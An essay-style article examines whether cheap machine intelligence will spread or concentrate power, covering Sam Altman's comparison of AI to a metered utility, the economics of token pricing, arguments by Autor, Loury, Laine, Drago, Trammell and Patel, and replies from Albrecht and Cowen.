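# Cheap machine intelligence and the concentration of power

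## What it would mean for intelligence to become a utility

Cheap machine intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that does mental work, such as drafting a contract or writing software, at a small and falling fraction of what a person would cost. Some writers on economics and politics expect it to give everyone abilities that only a few have had. Others expect influence over people to pass from those who have it now to whoever owns the machines or controls the most capable ones. In discussing these possibilities, both supporters and critics of the AI companies compare AI to a public utility, such as an electricity or water company.

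Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this comparison on March 11, 2026, at the asset manager BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington. He said that OpenAI sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" and that people will buy it from the company "on a meter". Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* is a transcript of the conversation. Altman had a friendly interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, who sits on OpenAI's board, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out. Some accounts date the speech to May, probably because a clip of it appeared on X on May 25. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* reproduced the clip and called the appearance recent, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, had already reported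 the speech on March 12.

In the same conversation Altman said that he wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, had called this goal "well within grasp". A month after the essay, he repeated the phrase "too cheap to meter" at a Federal Reserve conference, according to Lichtenberg (2025), *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*. The phrase comes from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who predicted in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity that cheap at home. Power companies disliked the prediction. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating dismissed it as a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel had been free, customers would still have had to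 pay for power stations and wires.

That objection carries over to AI. Running a model may become very cheap, but somebody still has to pay for the chips, the buildings and the power supply, and Altman said he had never seen another industry that must commit so much money so far in advance. "Too cheap to meter" also does not mean free. The Atlantic Council notes that New York in Strauss's day charged a flat fee for water because the city's utility saw no need for meters. Altman himself describes a business that charges by use, at least while capacity is short, and the abundance he promises depends on OpenAI building enough capacity. If it cannot, he said, the price rises and intelligence "kind of goes to rich people", or society rations it by central planning.

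### From the chip to the user

Modern AI runs on compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity they use. Developers need compute for both training and inference. In training, a very large number of chips processes a mass of data for weeks or months, and the result, in Altman's words, is "really just a file of numbers". In inference, the developer, or anyone else who has the file, runs the model to answer requests. Altman compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second in which an adult then solves a physics problem. The cost of training comes before the first sale, while every answer adds to the cost of inference. Suppliers measure inference in tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Altman's essay *Three Observations* lists training compute, inference compute and data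 as the chief resources behind a model's capability.

A model is a file. Developers of closed models keep the file on their own servers and sell only the answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download and run on their own machines. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. At the summit, Altman judged that American companies led at the frontier and in closed models, while Chinese companies led in open models and offered the cheapest inference for models about two generations old.

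Several businesses stand between the factory and the person who asks a question. Nvidia and AMD design chips, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. Other companies build the data centres and supply power and cooling. A model developer owns or rents that capacity, trains models on it and sells inference through its own products or to firms that build products with it. A shortage at any stage holds back every later stage; Altman mentioned turbines, voltage transformers and memory factories. The businesses also overlap. Nvidia and Amazon supply OpenAI and invest in it, and OpenAI is developing its own inference chip. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, writes in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that each layer, from infrastructure to finished products, improves the others.

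"The owners of AI" may therefore mean chip makers, data-centre companies or model developers, and one group's income is often another's cost. Altman expects the scientific principles of AI to become common knowledge, short enough to print on a T-shirt, and companies to differ perhaps most in how much infrastructure they have. If he is right, owning the infrastructure to run AI will be a bigger advantage than knowing how to build it.

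### Where the comparison with electricity holds and where it fails

In 1961, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that companies might sell computing power as they sell water or electricity, and cloud companies now routinely do something similar. AI inference also fits this model well, because suppliers meter it, customers can use it for almost anything, and providing it at scale requires expensive construction first. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's three mobile operators already sell monthly token allowances much like mobile data bundles. Daily token use in China rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion by March 2026.

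A token is a poor unit of supply, however. Different models cut the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the same text can need up to fifteen times as many in one language as in another. The work behind each token varies too. To produce one, a chip must read the model's active numbers from memory, but a single reading can serve many users at once. Each user's own conversation needs a further reading. If W is the amount that the users share, K the amount for one conversation and n the number of users whom the chip serves together, then each user's token takes

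W/n + K.

Suppose that W is 100 and K is 1. A user alone on the chip takes up 101 units per token, while a user who shares it with 31 others takes up about 4, so the same answer can take about 24 times as many units. Aun and colleagues prove from this that no meter for single requests can simultaneously produce charges that add up, ignore who else is using the chip, and match the true cost exactly.

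Electricity companies have a similar accounting problem, because their fixed costs do not vary with each customer's use. They charge for capacity separately from consumption, and Aun and colleagues propose much the same for AI. Differences in quality are a bigger problem for the comparison. A kilowatt-hour provides the same energy whether it comes from a dam or a coal plant, but tokens from a weak model and a strong one do not do the same work, and OpenAI sells versions of one model generation at prices that differ by a factor of ten. Even with a single model, the number of tokens is a poor measure of what the customer gets. By OpenAI's own figures, better handling of stored context raised one model's score on the public tasks of a reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while it used a sixth as many output tokens. Friar concludes that the cost of a successful result is the right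 measure. Two people with equal token allowances may therefore get very unequal help, and the one who gets less may not know it, because customers find it hard to detect when a supplier has substituted a cheaper model.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, raises the more radical objection that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts at all. Describing AI progress in school grades, for instance, measures it only if the steps between grades lie along one dimension. The objection is a reason to doubt talk of "units of intelligence", including Altman's. But companies can still sell mental work by the token, just as law firms sell it by the hour without a theory of legal talent.

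Electricity also serves any purpose. A power company does not know whether a socket feeds a lamp or a printing press, and cannot control which it is. An AI model has to process a request to answer it, so the supplier can inspect the request and the developer can train the model to refuse. Aun and colleagues design a system that checks whether a request is legal before sending it to any model. Altman has written that users should have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on". Whoever sets those bounds can control customers in a way that a power company cannot.

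Finally, "utility" has a legal meaning as well as a commercial one, and Altman's remark about the meter draws only on the commercial one. Once homes and industry depended on electricity, governments took an interest in its monopolies and its reliability. *The Electric Century* describes heavy regulation of private companies in the United States and mostly state ownership in many other countries. AI companies buy electricity under such rules, but no similar rules cover the tokens they sell. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calls this a hidden subsidy from ratepayers and the environment to AI shareholders. The size of the subsidy depends on the price one puts on pollution, but the legal difference exists at any price. When Altman repeated the comparison at a G20 meeting later in 2026, a columnist replied in The Citizen's *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* that the comparison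 was a reason for strict regulation. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) goes further and describes a hypothetical shared public pool of models and computing power, with pricing rules to keep richer users from getting better service.

### Power and three kinds of elite

Power is the ability to decide what happens to other people. It becomes more concentrated when fewer people decide and the rest have fewer means to stop them. This can happen even when the price is low. For example, a town may buy very cheap water from a company it cannot replace or overrule.

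An elite is a group with lasting influence over others' decisions. Senior lawyers, doctors and scientists get that influence largely from credentials, meaning the degrees, licences and reputations that mark them as able to do difficult mental work. Owners get it from controlling land, companies or machines that others need. Ministers, judges and generals get it from offices that give them the right to command. Many people have more than one of these sources of influence, and cheap intelligence can weaken one while strengthening another.

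A law firm might have five partners, who own it, and forty employed lawyers, who search old cases and draft documents. The employed lawyers earn well because few people can do this work. If an AI system comes to do most of it for a small fraction of their salaries, and clients keep paying the old fees, the partners can manage with ten lawyers and keep the difference. Legal credentials have then lost value, while ownership of the firm has gained it. But rival firms can buy the same system, and competition then pushes fees down and passes the saving to clients. If only one company sells a system good enough for legal work, it can raise its price until it captures most of the saving. Judges and legislators still decide what a machine may do in court and who must answer for its mistakes.

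The example assumes that AI replaces legal skill. The economist Loury (2026) uses lawyers to illustrate how AI could instead increase the advantage of the most skilled. A leading lawyer with AI tools can survey more case law and draft faster, while still judging what matters. Both effects could occur in the same firm, making the partners' credentials more valuable and their juniors' credentials less so.

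### Three questions that the debate runs together

Loury's essay is about whether being clever will still be an economic advantage. AI may complement human intelligence by making capable people more productive, or substitute for it by doing work that used to require them. He compares the substitute to eyeglasses, which stopped poor sight from shutting people out of most jobs, even though they did not give everyone perfect sight. A nurse with a diagnostic tool might come close to a specialist's judgment in some cases. Loury expects AI to act mainly as a complement in the near to medium term, and so to widen inequality before it narrows it. He bases this forecast on examples and economic reasoning and offers no measurements.

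Who profits from selling intelligence is a separate question. Loury says that the rents from frontier systems may go to a few firms and their owners. In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep something in supply, which the seller earns because the thing is scarce. Loury makes this point in a paragraph about the rewards of exceptional talent, but a programmer's pay depends on what she can add to the machine's work, while the supplier's rent depends on how many rivals can offer an equally good machine.

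Cheap machine intelligence also raises the question of whether rulers will still need other people. Governments have needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and employers have needed workers. This gives people some power over those above them, because they can strike, resign or refuse an order. At the summit, Altman said that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that the balance changes if people find it hard "to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI. He added that he did not think anyone knew what to do about it. Lichtenberg reported the remark mainly as a warning about jobs, but people who lose their jobs to machines may lose the power to withhold work as well as their wages.

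These questions can have different answers. If dozens of companies sold equally good models at barely more than cost, none would earn much rent, and professional skill might lose most of its premium, yet a government could buy enough machine labour from them to do without many of its clerks. If a single supplier made enormous profits from models that still needed skilled people to direct them, those people would remain well paid, and the state would still depend on their work and their taxes. Tom's Guide cites critics who ask what happens if a handful of companies control advanced reasoning, if only some people can afford the better versions, and if governments come to depend on private systems. Lower prices would help more people afford the better versions but might make governments more dependent, since officials have more reason to rely on a system when it costs them little.

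## The case that cheap intelligence weakens elites

There are several arguments that cheap machine intelligence will spread power, and they concern different elites. Some are about professionals with credentials, and others are about large companies and governments, which have an advantage over individuals partly because they can afford to employ many clever people. All the arguments depend on ordinary people having access to AI that works well enough and stays cheap, but some require much stronger versions of these assumptions than others.

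### A substitute for cleverness

Loury's comparison of AI with eyeglasses works because glasses do nothing for people who already see well. AI would likewise narrow the gap between people only if it helped the less able more than the most able. Suppose two people score 40 and 100 at some kind of mental work. If a machine can do the work by itself and scores 80, it is a substitute for ability. The weaker person hands the work over and reaches 80, the stronger person carries on alone at 100, and the gap shrinks from 60 to 20. If the machine instead doubles whatever its user can do, it is a complement to ability. The weaker person still reaches 80, but the stronger person reaches 200, and the gap grows to 120.

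Loury says that cognitive ability and lifetime earnings are now substantially correlated. He thinks discipline, judgment and social intelligence could become relatively more valuable if AI weakens that link by substituting for cognitive ability. People with those qualities might form a different elite from the one that examinations now select.

Loury expects AI to widen inequality at first, and he borrows an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen to show how it could. Rosen explained that a slightly better singer could earn far more than the next best because records and radio carried her voice to millions. AI might do the same for a slightly better programmer. Using AI also takes judgment. In Loury's example, a junior analyst gets a polished financial report from an AI system within seconds and accepts it, while a more experienced colleague checks whether its assumptions make sense. Families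 with money and access to good schools are better placed to teach this judgment. The eyeglasses argument therefore depends on both cheap, equal access to AI and answers that people can trust without being able to check them, just as people can benefit from glasses without understanding optics.

### Expertise for people who could not buy it

Much of lawyers' and doctors' influence comes from giving advice that other people need and cannot easily get elsewhere. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), the labour economist David Autor argues that AI could reduce this dependence. He begins with a similar hope that failed. In 2005 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the early web company Netscape, marvelled that a 14-year-old in Romania or Bangalore had all the information and software he needed to apply knowledge however he liked. In Autor's view, computers then concentrated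 decisions among fewer people. Professionals used information to make decisions, so easier access to it left them more time for judgment and made that judgment more valuable, while computers took over the rule-following work of clerks and typists.

Autor expects AI to differ from older computers because it can help with judgment. Programmers had to write out every step for an older computer, so it could do only work whose rules somebody could state. Much professional work has no such rules. A doctor, for example, may recognise an illness from a pattern that she can't fully explain. AI instead learns from examples. Autor calls it an "inversion technology" because it could let many more people make decisions that elite experts now keep to themselves. He writes that it would weaken the monopolies of doctors over medical care, lawyers over documents, software engineers over code and professors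 over undergraduate teaching. Services would also become cheaper. He cites an estimate that over four decades American health care prices rose by about 200 percent relative to household incomes, and education prices by about 600 percent, partly because experts are expensive to employ.

His example of such a change is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with an extra master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians could once do. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Electronic records helped them, but Autor mostly credits institutions. Nurses and doctors who saw a shortage in the early 1960s set up training and certification, and fought the American Medical Association, the physicians' lobby, to change the rules. A profession can therefore lose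 exclusive control of well-paid work. But the campaign began about fifty years before the growth that Autor reports, and the main obstacles were legal ones that better AI would not remove by itself.

In Autor's version of the argument, nurses or legal assistants with sound basic training and good tools take over part of what doctors and senior lawyers do. He does not expect AI to let untrained people do dangerous work. An online video about fuse boxes helps an electrician, he says, but a householder who follows it may be electrocuted if their fuse box differs from the one on the screen. He cites trials in which AI help raised the performance of weaker or newer workers most, and he describes his thesis as a claim about what people could achieve, not a forecast.

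*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that automation can raise or lower the pay for a job, depending on which tasks it takes over. Every job mixes tasks that need special knowledge with tasks that most workers could do. If a machine takes the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for what remains, and their pay rises. If it takes the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both did routine work. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39 percent and their numbers fell by 32 percent. Scanners and stock systems took over the inventory clerks' tracking and pricing and left them mostly counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13 percent and their numbers grew by 175 percent. Autor and Thompson found the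 same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

By this reasoning, AI that diagnoses illness would take over some of doctors' most expert work. Doctors might earn less, and nurse practitioners might earn more if the law let them use the new tools, though Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to resist. AI that only did doctors' paperwork would have the opposite effect. In software, AI takes over routine coding. Autor and Thompson think senior engineers, freed from that work, will probably earn more, while entry-level pay will fall because routine coding was the most skilled work junior engineers did. The established members of a profession could then gain at the expense of people trying to join it. The figures on clerks concern older software, and they measure pay, which is only a rough guide to influence.

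Opening a job to more people also does not necessarily make the job better. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) divide technologies into five kinds, one of which is "expertise-leveling", and conclude that only those that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers. They imagine an AI tool that guides uncertified people through aircraft repairs, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do them. Certified mechanics would no longer be the only people able to do the work, and the airline's owners might keep the savings.

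Levelling may also be brief. London cab drivers spent years memorising the city's streets, and navigation apps have since made that knowledge obsolete. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports an argument that treats app-guided Uber driving as an example of lower barriers to skilled work, but adds that AI equalises only while the gains still depend on workers. In an interview with Thoman in *A Smarter, More Hopeful Future of Work*, Autor said that apps now tell drivers where to go, and that the next wave could replace the drivers. That would give the cars' owners a new advantage without restoring the one cab drivers lost.

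The argument is simpler where there are few professionals to displace. People in rich countries worry that AI will displace lawyers, doctors and programmers, but *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) points out that poorer countries do not have enough of them. At the Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Altman said that in much of the developing world the alternative to a "ChatGPT doctor" is "nothing at all", as Lichtenberg reported. In Altman's example the patient consults the machine directly, whereas Autor wants a trained person in between. Because such places have hardly any local medical profession to weaken, the machine's advice would mainly reduce the advantage of the few families who can afford to travel to a doctor.

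Autor shares the hope for poorer countries. In January 2026 he told Frueh, in *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, that AI could make them more autonomous by giving them the equivalent of more expertise in medicine and engineering. But he distinguished what is possible from what is likely, and said market incentives steer AI much more than any idea of the public interest does.

### Small teams and newcomers

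A large company can employ lawyers, accountants, designers and programmers and spread their salaries over many products. A newcomer that needs five such specialists at $100,000 each must find $500,000 a year before it sells anything. If AI did their work for a twentieth of the price, the newcomer would need $25,000, which a household might be able to borrow. The large company could make the same saving, but it would lose the protection from new competitors that the old cost gave it. Cheap AI would therefore weaken the elite that owns established firms, even if it did the work no better than the specialists.

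Loury allows that a small-business owner could perform functions that used to take several professionals. Most of the examples come from software. According to Lichtenberg, Altman described a coding task that would once have taken an expert days and that AI solved in five minutes, for less than a dollar's worth of tokens. Altman chose the task and sells the product, so his example does not show how often such savings occur. Autor and Thompson are more cautious, predicting that software work may attract people who understand what they want to build but lack deep technical skill. *Dream machine* (2026), a work of advocacy, predicts that AI will rebuild a "hollowed-out creative middle class". It relies on Autor's argument and on trials in which less experienced workers gained most. Such trials measure how well people do a given task, but an independent film-maker also has to find an audience.

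Every newcomer has trouble finding customers. If thousands of people can make the same app, the advantage goes to whoever controls the app store or already has a famous brand. The newcomer also needs AI that is reliable in several trades, since a firm with no lawyer may not notice a bad contract until somebody sues. And a newcomer that uses AI in place of five employees depends on one or two suppliers. If a supplier raises its price or closes the account, a large company can hire people again more easily than a household can.

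### Citizens and officials

Officials have more time and staff than the people who try to hold them to account. A county might publish a 900-page budget, hundreds of contracts and the minutes of every committee, and almost nobody reads them. With AI, a resident could ask which contracts rose in price after the county signed them, or whether the winning firms had donated to councillors' campaigns, and get page numbers to check the answers. A local journalist could ask the same questions about every county in the state. Officials get part of their power from knowing more than outsiders do, and this use of AI would reduce that advantage.

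AI could also help citizens agree on what they want. If 20,000 people write to a ministry about a planned road, officials can ignore most of the letters because the writers want different things. A model could sort the letters by the writers' reasons, look for changes that both supporters and opponents would accept, and draft a proposal for the writers to vote on. If 15,000 of them backed it, officials would find it harder to dismiss than the separate letters.

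Processing a few hundred documents this way costs little, but it requires access to records. AI cannot find a crooked contract that the county never published. Accuracy matters more here than in most uses, since a false accusation harms an innocent person and makes the next true one easier to dismiss. When a model combines opinions, whoever chooses the questions can bias the result, so citizens need to be able to repeat the exercise themselves. Officials can also use the same tools against the public. Autor notes that some governments already use AI to watch their populations and identify dissidents. His explanation of why the hopes of 2005 failed applies here too, because a resident who finds a bad contract has information but still needs a court or an election to cancel it.

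### Cheap machines and cheap weapons

Citizens and small firms that rent intelligence by the token still depend on whoever owns the machines, so some people have wanted individuals to own the machines themselves. In the 1960s, computers were large, expensive, and made by companies such as IBM, and many on the American left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian hobbyists, the "hardware hackers", shared the left's suspicion of authority but loved the technology. They believed that small, cheap computers could free people, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, retells this history in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) because he wants a similarly decentralised future for AI.

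Barak does not claim that AI is on the same path. Developers make models more intelligent by using more compute, data and power, so AI is moving into ever larger data centres. The few who can afford such systems may capture all the value they produce, and he worries that concentration of power could be the "default path". He also sees bad signs in the United States falling behind in open-weight models and in the growing restrictions on closed models. But he denies that the technology settles the outcome, because people and legislators can decide how to trade efficiency and safety against individual freedom. He wants no company, government or AI to have a monopoly on intelligence. The hobbyists were asking for machines that soon became practical to build, while Barak is asking people to resist the direction in which the hardware is going. Their history is therefore a precedent for wanting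 computing power dispersed, but it gives his readers little reason to expect that AI will be.

George Orwell tied political freedom to the cost of weapons in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. He wrote that the most urgent question about the atomic bomb was how difficult it was to manufacture. He thought expensive weapons tend to bring despotism, but "when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, the common people have a chance". People could make muskets almost anywhere, and Orwell credited them with the success of the American and French revolutions. Tanks, battleships and bombers needed heavy industry, and by his count the number of states able to fight a major war had fallen from five in 1939 to three. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world into barbarism, but might also have ended the centralised police state.

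AI belongs partly to each of Orwell's classes of weapon. A frontier model resembles a battleship because only a few organisations can afford to train one. A finished open-weight model is more like a musket, since copying the file costs almost nothing and an ordinary computer can run the smaller models. But a town with a gunsmith could make more muskets, while people who download a model must wait for a wealthy developer to publish the next one. Customers who buy intelligence by the token don't even have the file, and the supplier can refuse their next request.

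Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A cheap model may likewise be no use against an opponent with a better one. He had already seen technology fail to disperse power as people hoped. They had expected the aeroplane to abolish frontiers and the radio to bring nations together, but he thought both had done the reverse.

### Good enough for most purposes

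Most mental work has no opponent, however, and the case for dispersal is strongest there because it doesn't require everyone to have equally good AI. A parent who wants to know whether a child's rash needs a doctor, or a shopkeeper who has to fill in a tax form, needs a correct answer and gains little from a more brilliant one. Autor made a similar point about medicine to Thoman: much care requires skill but "isn't at the frontier", so with the right tools more people could provide it. In the earlier example, two people scored 40 and 100. If a task requires a score of 70, only the stronger person can do it unaided, and she can charge the other for her help. Once a machine that scores 80 is cheap, both can do the task. A machine that scores 200 makes no difference to this task, even if only the rich can afford one.

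This version of the argument is compatible with much of what the pessimists say. The best models may stay expensive or closed, open-weight models may lag behind them, and a few companies may do all the training. If last year's model already met a person's needs, that person is no worse off. Loury may also be right that the most talented will pull further ahead in income. Inequality can rise while people depend less on elites. A patient who no longer needs a specialist's permission or advice has gained some independence, even if the specialist has become richer.

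This still depends on several conditions. An adequate model has to remain available, either as a file that people possess or from several competing suppliers. Poor people have to be able to afford it, and they also need a phone, a connection and enough schooling to describe the problem. The model must be reliable, though how reliable depends on the alternative. One that is right nine times in ten may be far better than no doctor but far worse than a good one. The standard for "good enough" also has to stay fixed, and it rises where people compete. A tenant may lose her case because her landlord's lawyers bought a better model, whereas a village clinic is no worse off when a hospital in the capital buys one.

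## The case that owners gain because workers are no longer needed

People who can consult cheap AI depend less on lawyers and doctors, but their employers may also need them less. If AI takes over the work that gives most people their income and bargaining power, the owners of the machines could gain power even if everyone can use equally good AI and no company has a monopoly.

### What money could buy

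Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), set out this argument in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. By capital he means factories, data centres, software and the money that buys them. He assumes "labour-replacing AI", which does almost every task that people now earn wages for, including physical tasks, better or more cheaply than they can. An owner who wants more work done can then buy more machines instead of hiring people.

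Laine thinks talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Rich employers often can't recognise it, there isn't much of it, and the best people tend to care more about their own projects than about a salary. For example, the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. AI would remove these difficulties. Once somebody has shown that an AI is a good researcher, anyone with enough chips can run copies of it. The copies compete with one another, which keeps their price down, and they have no artistic vision or love of elegance to protect.

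Suppose one fund has $100 million to spend on inventing a better battery and a rival has $10 million. Today the smaller fund might still win by persuading the right five people to join. If both funds rent copies of the same AI researcher, the richer one can rent ten times as many, and the poorer one has no obvious way to make up the difference, even though both have equal access to the AI.

Laine then considers how people from outside the existing elites have changed the world. He agrees that founding a company has become easier. But once AI can do the founder's job too, an investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies itself and would have no reason to back a stranger with an idea. AI would overtake scientists soonest in fields where answers are easy to check. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek gained influence partly because brilliant new worldviews were rare, and AI could produce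 them in large numbers. Politics might change least, since voters probably want a human to do the job and politicians make the rules. AI could therefore help newcomers for some years and then shut them out, once a fund can buy everything a founder contributes.

With those routes closed, people who own a lot when labour-replacing AI arrives would keep their lead. Laine doubts that politics would change this. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come only from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Governments competing over AI would also want to attract the owners of capital, so they would be reluctant to tax them heavily.

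Poverty is not his main worry. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to double sixteen times before that share could provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth, and a fast enough AI boom might produce that much growth. His best case is a society like a richer, more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well but hardly anyone without capital can affect the wider world.

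This whole argument assumes that AI replaces labour. If inventing the battery still takes a gifted chemist, the fund has to persuade her to work on it.

### States that live off AI

A government that taxes its workers has a reason to make them productive. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could remove this reason, as oil has in some countries. Many rentier states, which get most of their income from a natural resource, have neglected their people. This neglect is part of what economists call the resource curse. The intelligence curse would be the same loss of incentive in states and companies that get their income from AI.

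The incentive is fairly new. In his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Anton Korinek describes how land was the scarce resource for most of history and people were expendable, until the Industrial Revolution made labour scarce. Laine thinks competition between industrial states then favoured those with good schools, a prosperous middle class and enough freedom for science to flourish, so even self-interested rulers could want these things.

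Suppose the government collects 30 percent of whatever the economy produces. It spends a dollar on schooling, and the pupils later produce an extra $4. The treasury gets back $1.20, so ministers have a financial reason to fund schools even if they don't care about children. If AI then does most of what the pupils trained for, and the schooling adds only $1 of output, the treasury gets back 30 cents. A dollar of schooling has to add about $3.33 of output to pay for itself. If it adds $2, the country still gains but the treasury loses. A data centre that added $4 for the same dollar would return $1.20, so a minister who thought only about revenue would build the data centre instead.

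Employers make a similar calculation. Technology companies have offered programmers free meals and laundry because a programmer could leave for a rival. They would have no reason to do this for workers they didn't need. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the oil version, because an oil state still needs people to run its offices and police its streets. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of a state's revenue that comes from company taxes as a warning sign. That share was 11.5 percent in the average OECD country in 2022.

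The schooling calculation counts only revenue, but votes, fear of revolt and conscience already account for a lot of public spending. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, because pensioners vote and most other voters think it right. Drago and Laine accept that governments also have a reason to look after people who can threaten their hold on power, through elections or unrest. They expect fear of revolt to fade as AI improves surveillance and drones, and they point out that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later. Among oil states, Norway and Oman have spent on their people, while Equatorial Guinea's ruling circle has kept most of the money. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

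Public spending would also become easier to afford. If AI made a country ten times richer, schools that cost the same as before would take a tenth of their present share of its income. So although the government would gain less from educating people, it would also give up less to do it. Drago and Laine answer that states compete, so a state that spends its tax revenue from AI on its people may fall behind one that spends it on more AI. Their argument is therefore most plausible for a government that has dangerous foreign rivals and voters with little power.

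### Fortunes that grow apart

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ask how unequal ownership itself could become. They begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In his account, this continues until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

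Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers. Suppose a country's owners have 100 machines that earn $10 each. They build another 100, but there are too few workers to run them all, and each machine's earnings drop to $4. The owners' total income falls from $1,000 to $800, while workers, now scarcer relative to machines, can ask for higher wages. This has kept the rich from getting further and further ahead of everyone else simply by accumulating more. If the new machines needed no workers, earnings might drop only to $9 each, and the owners' income would rise to $1,800. Owners gain from doubling the number of machines only if the earnings of each fall by less than half. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as strong evidence that, at least in the United States, capital has not been a good enough substitute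 for labour to support Piketty's account.

Full automation here means that machines can make everything people value, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is plentiful. People might still work, and even earn high wages. But the owners' income would grow so much faster that the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, would fall towards zero.

Income would then become at least as unequal as ownership. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, since the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of those shares and the poorer half own 1 percent. The highest figure on record for any country's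 income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The homes that many poorer Americans own would bring them little of the new income, because an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots and the very rich won't want to buy it.

Unequal ownership alone would not make fortunes diverge. If a family has wealth W, earns a return r on it each year and saves a share s of that return, then after t years it has

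W × (1 + s × r)^t.

If one family has $10 million and another has $1 million, and both earn 8 percent a year and save half of it, both fortunes grow by 4 percent a year and the first family stays ten times richer. This is roughly Laine's static future as Scott Alexander summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where everyone has equally good AI investment advice and so earns the same return. If the richer family instead earns 10 percent and saves four-fifths of it, its fortune grows by 8 percent a year, and it is 66 times richer after fifty years and about 436 times richer after a century. If the poorer family has no wages to help it catch up, and there is no limit to what machines can usefully do, nothing in this calculation closes the gap.

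If only saving rates differed, the most patient families would eventually be the richest, including some that began with little. Higher returns for the rich would protect those who start ahead. Trammell and Patel expect these higher returns to last because fast-growing young companies mostly stay private, and only large investors can afford to examine them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. Such firms also bring new people into the elite by making founders and early employees rich, but that would end if the founders were AI systems that somebody already owned. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might instead make it cheaper to pool small savings and invest them well.

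Trammell and Patel also assume that everyone faces the same tax rate and that no shock destroys fortunes. Heirs have often wasted their inheritances, but a family can set up a trust that prevents them from spending the money, and AI might enforce such trusts for longer. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, progressive tax on capital could contain the inequality.

### What other economists replied

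In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that the owners' share of income could rise, perhaps to 70 or 80 percent, but sees no good reason to expect 100. Investors stop adding machines when the yearly return on a new one no longer covers its loss in value plus the extra they want for waiting to spend their money. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's model is better. If it loses 30 percent a year and investors want another 3 percent, each new machine has to earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. A lasting shortage of anything, such as land, could eventually push the return below that. Investors would then stop adding machines, and workers would keep some share of income. Albrecht adds that a tax on capital would discourage investment, so workers would bear part of it through lower wages.

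Albrecht's argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that labour's share of income will fall to zero, but it gives less reason to expect workers to keep their power. By Trammell and Patel's figures, workers in rich countries have historically received 60 to 80 percent of income, so a fall to 20 or 30 percent would still greatly weaken them. If land is the scarce resource, much of the income would go to landowners.

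Tyler Cowen, replying in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), doubts that capital will come close to replacing labour any time soon. He also points out that when AI makes services cheaper, wages buy more. A worker can therefore become richer even as labour's share of the economy falls. That would matter a great deal to her, but it wouldn't restore her power to stop production by striking.

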